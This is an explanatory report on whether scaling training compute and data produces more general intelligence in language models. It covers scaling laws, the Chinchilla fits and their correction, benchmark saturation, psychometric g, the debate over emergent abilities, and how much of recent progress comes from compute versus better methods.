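# Does scaling compute and training data produce more general intelligence, and can cognitive benchmarks measure it?

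## What scale, general intelligence and benchmarks are

Scaling an AI model means training it with more computation and data, usually while making the model larger. Most of the debate about scaling concerns large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and can answer questions, write code and work through mathematical problems. Krakauer showed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the best scores on every major test of these models rose between 2020 and 2025, in subjects as different as general knowledge and programming. Researchers disagree about whether that rise amounts to more general intelligence or to a growing number of separate skills, and about whether the tests can distinguish the two.

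The answer matters to anyone forecasting AI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that models get better at predicting text "smoothly and predictably" as their size, data and computation grow. A forecaster who can guess how much computation developers will buy can therefore estimate how well a future model will predict text. But most people care less about text prediction than about whether the model will be able to keep a company's accounts or design an experiment. If ability is general, progress on tested tasks is evidence about untested ones. If it is a bundle of separate skills, forecasters have to predict each skill on its own, and a high mark in a law examination is little evidence of ability at other tasks.

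### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Prediction error, which researchers call loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one hundredth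 gives 4.6, and certainty gives 0. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not make it artificially low. Developers usually add later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a simple rule for estimating it:

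$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out the corrections takes about 4 more. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, this is because the software has to compute one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the model's intermediate results, and each set takes about as many operations as the original pass.

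A much-cited example is Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) = 5.88 \times 10^{23} \approx 6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need between 18 and 19 years to do that much arithmetic.

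The table applies the same rule to Chinchilla and three other models. The sizes and token counts for the three older models come from Hoffmann and colleagues. Those for Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper about a multilingual training set.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
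| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Chinchilla but took nearly three times as much compute to train, so a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

The rule is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14% above the figure in the table. The GPT-3 paper leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the text, because it typically took less than a tenth of the compute in models of the time. Attention takes a larger share when a model handles longer stretches of text at once, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of studying scaling, includes a separate term for that length. *ÜberWeb* counts only the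 active parameters in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. These details matter when two models' compute differs by 10%, but not much when it differs tenfold.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for many years one of the most popular, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. A model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and its score is the average. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Other benchmarks need different marking rules. For example, a program may run the code that a model wrote and check the output, or a second model may grade an essay. The same model can get a different score if the items or the marking rule change.

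Since the number of items is limited, luck plays a part as well. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 90% score on a 1,000-item test is a little under one percentage point. Two models scoring around 90% must differ by about 2.6 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so a one-point lead on a test of this size is weak evidence that one model is better.

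Near the top of the scale, the gaps between the best models become too small to distinguish from this noise, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. When the leading scores are indistinguishable but lower, the paper calls this stagnation, since a new kind of model may well widen the gaps again. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

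They rated 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. In each of those, the gap between the first and fifth models was less than about 0.6 of its standard error (which they calculated cautiously, by treating each benchmark as if it had far fewer items than it has). Their index doesn't account for how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Saturation was more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but this trend was not statistically significant.

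If a saturated benchmark was a valid test of some task, the models have mastered that task. But the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, so a flat line at the top of its chart is not evidence that progress has stopped.

### Three meanings of "general"

People who call an intelligence general may mean that it has a broad range of abilities, that its abilities are correlated, or that it learns quickly. Much of the argument about AI comes from mixing up these meanings.

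Breadth is the everyday meaning: doing well on many tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned it into a measurement. They plot the share of items that a system solves, ψ(*h*), against the difficulty *h* of the items. The area under the curve, Ψ, is the system's capability. Its generality depends on how cleanly the curve drops, and they measure that through a quantity called spread:

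$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Generality is 1/*S*. Suppose that one system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the items at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0, which makes it perfectly general up to its limit. The second has a spread of 5, because it fails on some easy items while solving some hard ones, as a specialist does.

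Psychologists who study intelligence testing usually use "general intelligence" to mean a correlation across a group of people, in which those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer stresses that the term in this sense describes how abilities vary together, not how many there are. Because the correlation describes a group, it can't be calculated from the scores of a single person or model.

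Learning speed is the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task quickly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "potential" view of general intelligence and note that testing it requires controlled learning conditions. An ordinary test measures what someone can do now, regardless of how much learning it took. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on learning speed.

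Breadth, the ability to learn quickly, and correlated scores can each occur without the others. A program that stored the answers to a thousand examinations would have breadth, at least on those examinations, but could not learn anything. A two-year-old child is bad at nearly everything but learns very quickly. If three pupils score 10%, 20% and 30% on arithmetic, and each gets the same score on spelling and geography, their scores correlate perfectly across subjects even though all three do badly. If all three scored 98% on everything, they would have breadth, but their scores would not vary, so there would be no correlation to measure. Saturated benchmarks cause the same problem for anyone studying correlations between models.

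Real data show similar splits. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no single factor that explained more than 12.3% of the variation in results. Some people were still very general, meaning that they reliably solved the mazes up to a certain difficulty, though this generality is narrow because all the items were mazes. On a test of finding the missing letter in a series, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions scored well but were less general than most of the 48 humans, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

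Scores on an intelligence test can rise while the correlations between its parts weaken. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found this pattern when it compared Austrians who took the same test in 2005, 2011 and 2018. Krakauer reports something similar for AI models, though from groups of only eight and four.

Rising benchmark scores are therefore most directly evidence about breadth. To assess correlation, researchers have to compare many models, and to assess speed, they have to know what a model was already trained on.

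### Spearman and the general factor

The idea that correlations between tests reveal a general intelligence goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 published results from a boys' preparatory school. His six measures were the boys' ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability, and how fine a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All fifteen correlations among them were positive, ranging from 0.40 (pitch and music) to 0.83 (classics and French), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman attributed this to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left open what it might be. His sample was tiny, and the correlation he relied on most came from 22 boys. However, *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks such positive correlations among the most replicated findings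 in psychology. Statisticians can summarise them with a general factor, or *g*, a single dimension that usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation across many tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead. Later psychologists reconciled the two views by arranging specific abilities in a hierarchy beneath a general one, as Pothos and Widdows (2025) recount in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*.

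Researchers still dispute whether *g* causes the correlations or only summarizes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares a causal *g* to temperature, which makes the readings of several thermometers correlate as they are carried from place to place, and a summary *g* to an economic index, which condenses many figures into one without causing them. The existence of a general ability has wide support, and *Beyond Simple Averaging*, a 2026 paper on combining intelligence tests, describes a broad consensus on it. Critics answer that a century of research has produced no agreement on what *g* consists of, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that positing it creates an "illusion of explanation". Some rival accounts explain the correlations without a general ability. In sampling theory, test scores correlate because any two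 tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. In the mutualism model, abilities help one another grow during childhood, as language helps reasoning, and end up correlated even if their natural limits were unrelated. However, some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, which sampling theory has difficulty explaining, and one critic of mutualism argues that *g* is already stable from the age of three, too early for mutual growth to have produced it. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed that argument. Test scores alone may never settle the matter, because a simple version of the mutualism model and a model with one common cause predict exactly the same correlations. Deciding between them requires evidence about how the abilities develop and how they work within individuals.

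## How compute and data lower prediction error, and what that does for tasks

Researchers can forecast how far a larger training run will lower a model's prediction error much more reliably than they can forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. They forecast error using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. To forecast abilities, they also need to know how error relates to task scores, and that relationship is clear for some tasks but noisy for others.

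### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that error follows a power law in parameters, in tokens and in compute, as long as a shortage of something else doesn't hold the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same factor, wherever on the curve one starts. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of data, they fitted

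$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the error by 2 to the power of −0.076, or 0.95. The exponent is −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so doubling the data multiplies the error by 0.94, and using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89. By this formula, halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's depth and width, the error changed by only a few percent.

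Their fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly this for two years. Models grew from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, while the training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and data. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found the lowest error at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so error is lowest at a size in between. Third, they fitted a formula to all the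 results at once. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, there should be about 3.2 times as many of each.

They tested this advice with Chinchilla, a much smaller model than Gopher trained on much more text with about the same compute. It beat Gopher on nearly every task. In March 2022, its MMLU score was already above 63.4%, the average forecast from 73 competitive forecasters for the best model by June 2023.

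The disagreement with Kaplan has several explanations. Training software makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and then gradually smaller ones. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, which made training on modest amounts of data look less effective than it is. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and results from small models can be unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They found no law with 4 combinations, a visible one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. A smooth line through a few small models can therefore mislead researchers, as it did across the field between 2020 and 2022.

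### The formula and a worked example

The formula from the third method is the most widely used scaling law. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

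These values turned out to be wrong, although the advice was right. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20 and the original paper's other two methods also recommended about 20. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and fitted the formula again. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset, and its fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected fit is *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. This fit is also uncertain, because the colours gave each prediction error only to within about 0.01 and the standard error of *B* is more than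 half its value. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original analysis under various changes and also confirmed its advice.

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla on ten times as much data, which takes a hundred times the compute. The table shows the error each fit predicts.

| Part of the error | Chinchilla, published fit | Ten times both, published fit | Chinchilla, corrected fit | Ten times both, corrected fit |
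|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error (*E*) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With the published values, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.12. A second hundredfold increase lowers it by only another 0.06, because the two penalties are already smaller. No amount of compute takes the error below *E*. With the corrected fit, the first hundredfold increase lowers the error by only 0.09.

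An error of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of 14.4%, and an error of 1.81 means 16.3%. A perfect predictor would average 18.5%.

Small differences in error can go with large differences in ability. The published formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher's size and data, 0.06 above Chinchilla's (0.03 in the corrected fit). Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU and averaged 10.7 points higher on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers.

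The gains were also uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Two of the four BIG-bench tasks where it did worse tested mathematical induction and logical arguments. Nobody could have predicted this from the smooth curve, because prediction error is an average over every token in ordinary text. A skill might matter for only one token in a thousand. If the model's error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the model goes from nearly hopeless to fairly good at them, but its average error falls by only 0.004.

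### The demand for text

The formula also shows why data may limit scaling. With the published values, a model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have an error of 1.85. Getting below that takes more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, for the best use of compute, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is already more than their estimate for a 1-trillion-parameter model.

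The Chinchilla advice of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers therefore use far more text per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer costs more to train to the same error but less for each answer. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that error stays predictable with this extra training. They forecast the error of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter, from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

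Repeating text and adding synthetic text written by other models can both stretch the supply, but the formula can't predict how either affects error. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their dataset, so *D* in their formula stands for fresh text. The formula's constants are also specific to the kind of text they used. Besiroglu and colleagues cite one study in which better data shifted the best balance towards larger models and fewer tokens, so how much a token helps depends on the quality of the data.

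### Few-shot learning and sudden abilities

Low prediction error is useful to most people only if it brings other abilities with it. The most influential early evidence that it does came from GPT-3. In few-shot prompting, a user gives the model a few solved examples and a new problem, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that this worked much better in larger models, and that GPT-3 sometimes came close to systems trained for a single task, though it still struggled on some datasets. With five examples per subject, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. That score is poor by later standards, but GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and no one had set out to teach it the subjects in the test.

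Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In the paper's charts, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Four- and five-digit problems required 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as did beating chance on MMLU. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, cites a list of 137 such abilities that Wei and colleagues compiled.

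Models that do no better than chance on a task at every size tested may still improve with more scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or the training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough.

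Wei and colleagues also cautioned that the threshold for each ability isn't fixed, since better training data could lower it. Still, if abilities can appear without warning, tests on today's models can't show what the next models will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

### The objection from marking

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a point is *p*¹⁰.

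| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily down the first column. Counting wrong tokens shows this progress, but giving credit only for perfect answers shows almost none until 80%, followed by a sharp rise. Small tests add to the effect, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question will usually score zero on 100 questions and appear unable to do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

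"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. Scores jumped with model size when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In a wider survey of BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

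Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had measured prediction error on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell even in small models whose scores were flat. But they thought all-or-nothing marking was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without error. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 10% to 30% still gets no credit if another option is at 35%. They regraded one family of models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

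Some sudden improvements in task performance still appear under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a second multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining error fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the way answers are scored explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in smooth measures and in models' internal states during a single training run.

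*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a further, practical problem with the objection. The all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, since a program that is 95% correct may not run. The paper also suggests that the choice of smooth measures may partly reflect hindsight, because researchers tend to look for them after seeing the jump. The calculation with ten tokens, for example, explains the jump, but someone watching only the scores in 2019 would still have been surprised by it.

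Luck may account for some of the jumps that remain under better marking. Training starts from random parameters and uses a random text order, and researchers normally train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the randomness. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some runs generalised well and others failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could easily see a sudden breakthrough. The clusters remained when the team measured error on a continuous scale.

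They found something similar on MMLU. They randomised the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. Some copies learned to give answers in the multiple-choice format, and others scored near zero. When they used a model three times as large, every copy learned the format. This suggests that forecasters should estimate the probability that a model of a given size acquires a skill. But no one has repeated a frontier training run hundreds of times, so it is uncertain how much luck matters in the largest models.

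### How many tasks improve predictably

Gadre and colleagues had reported encouraging results on tasks as well as on error. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and related each model's prediction error *L* to its share of wrong answers:

$$\text{share of wrong answers} = \epsilon - k\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

The constants ε, *k* and γ are fitted to the data. Using experiments with 20 times less compute, the researchers predicted the largest model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point. However, they had chosen those tasks from a set of 46 because a model with just 154 million parameters already did clearly better than chance on them. They found error rates on individual tasks harder to predict than the average.

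Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks separately in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse as the models improved, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

Details of the set-up could change the results for a task. The curve for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was erratic in the data from Gadre and colleagues but clean in another group's data, where the questions had a different number of answer options. The text used to measure prediction error also matters. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one training set looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured error on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

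The 39% figure comes from small models. Gadre and colleagues trained none with more than about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 needed before it could do three-digit addition and less than a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. Many of the flat lines may belong to tasks that these models were too weak to begin. Even so, the problem remains for forecasters, who use such laws to predict the performance of large models from small ones. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their two sources of data may share biases they missed, and they call the laws unreliable "under current practice", which better measurement methods might improve.

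Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling, but the decline need not be permanent. TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, was built from questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance on it. The largest Gopher model did. With ten examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 43.7%, while Chinchilla, which used similar training compute, scored 66.7%. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation of inverse scaling from a counting task on which average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes. Successful runs kept improving as the models grew, but fewer runs succeeded, so the average dropped.

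An irregular curve may still be predictable by other means. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks, including some where performance levelled off or got worse with scale. The network used a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future value of the model's average prediction error. A version of the network that received only average probabilities also did worse, so averaging discards useful information. These forecasts are for runs already under way, which are easier to predict than runs that have not started.

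### When models with the same error have the same abilities

Prediction error is a better guide when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models that developers save in the course of training. For each one they measured the error on general text and the error on the correct answers to test questions. The two followed a formula of the same family as the scaling laws:

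$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

Here the two *E*s are the lowest errors the model could reach on each kind of material, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one ingredient of training at a time to see whether the curve shifted. Changing the model size or the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, made little or no difference. Even replacing the usual transformer network with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, had only a slight effect. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Two models that learn from the same data and reach the same error should therefore do about equally well on the test questions, even if they differ in size, tokenizer or architecture.

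*Small-Scale Experiments* calls this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another measure of prediction error) and relies on it without testing it again. The direct evidence is narrower than the name suggests, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers, not how often the model chose them. On a set of difficult science questions, their Mamba model fitted the formula well but never beat chance. This can happen because the right answer can become more probable while a wrong one remains more probable still.

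The correspondence between prediction error and task scores is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably. If every model with an error of 2.0 scores 40% on some task, a new model with that error will probably score about 40% too, so a developer can judge a new network design by its prediction error alone. But if no one has yet trained a model with an error as low as 1.8, the correspondence does not show whether the score at that error will rise gradually, level off or jump.

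A company that trains a larger model usually changes the mix of data as well, so a rise in scores from one generation to the next is seldom due to compute alone. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on a test of common sense and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Publicly available models from different developers also got different MMLU scores at the same average error. Ge and colleagues predicted scores more accurately when they gave some tokens more weight than others, which fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that the plain average loses information.

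## How much of the progress comes from compute, and whether newer training carries over

A new model usually has more training compute than its predecessor, but it also has better data and newer training methods, so we can't tell from its higher scores how much each contributed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a regression to separate these contributions. They concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, but only 32% of the differences among models in general.

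### What 809 models show

Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.789\,\log_{10} c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. δ is the improvement the whole field shared by a given period, ν is a developer's lasting advantage, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model.

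Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. That raises a score of 10% to about 20%, 50% to about 69%, and 90% to about 95%. The same change in odds adds fewer points near the top of the scale. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so a model that starts at 50% could plausibly end up anywhere between 60% and 76%.

The figures of 32% and 80 to 90% are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% is compute's share of the variation in scores across all 809 models. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, but many models with the same compute have different scores. Most of the 809 come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries were built on 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each modified version the token count of its base model. Two versions of the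 same base model are therefore assigned the same compute, and any difference between their scores is counted in ε, which accounts for 47% of the variation. Developers and shared progress together account for the remaining fifth or so.

The figure of 80 to 90% applies only to the best models, whose compute grew enormously. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The difference between the scores is 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual models. The last term is negative because GPT-4.5 did less well for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

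The 2.9 may be too high, because it was calculated as if a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount at every scale. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute would still supply about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two-thirds.

The compute figures for the big proprietary models are also estimates made by outsiders, but compute remained the main source of frontier gains when the researchers left those models out. On a second benchmark, which uses difficult math problems, compute explained about three-quarters of the best models' performance.

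A more serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Adding the ten excluded models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from later stages of training. The regression describes the period when developers improved their best models mainly by pretraining larger ones.

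### Better algorithms and better data

The regression also shows how much compute better methods save. Shared progress added 0.692 to the log-odds between the first period and the last. Since 10 to the power of 0.692/0.789 is about 7.5, a developer using the earlier methods would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. That is a factor of roughly 3.5 per year, which agrees with the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares. In those estimates, the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

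Differences between developers are larger. By the same calculation, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from uncounted compute, because Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic text, and the formula leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

The research group Epoch AI has produced faster estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and asked how quickly frontier models improved beyond what their extra compute would predict. The answer was 0.297 units a year. In three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share their training methods, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

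$$e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result is very sensitive to the 0.168 because it is in the exponent. Separately, the three families gave annual savings of 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range of uncertainty was 1× to 50×.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that compute efficiency improves about 10 times a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Meta has reported a gain of this size, saying that its Muse Spark model matches the older Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). But 10 times a year would imply a millionfold improvement over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models' designs are not very different.

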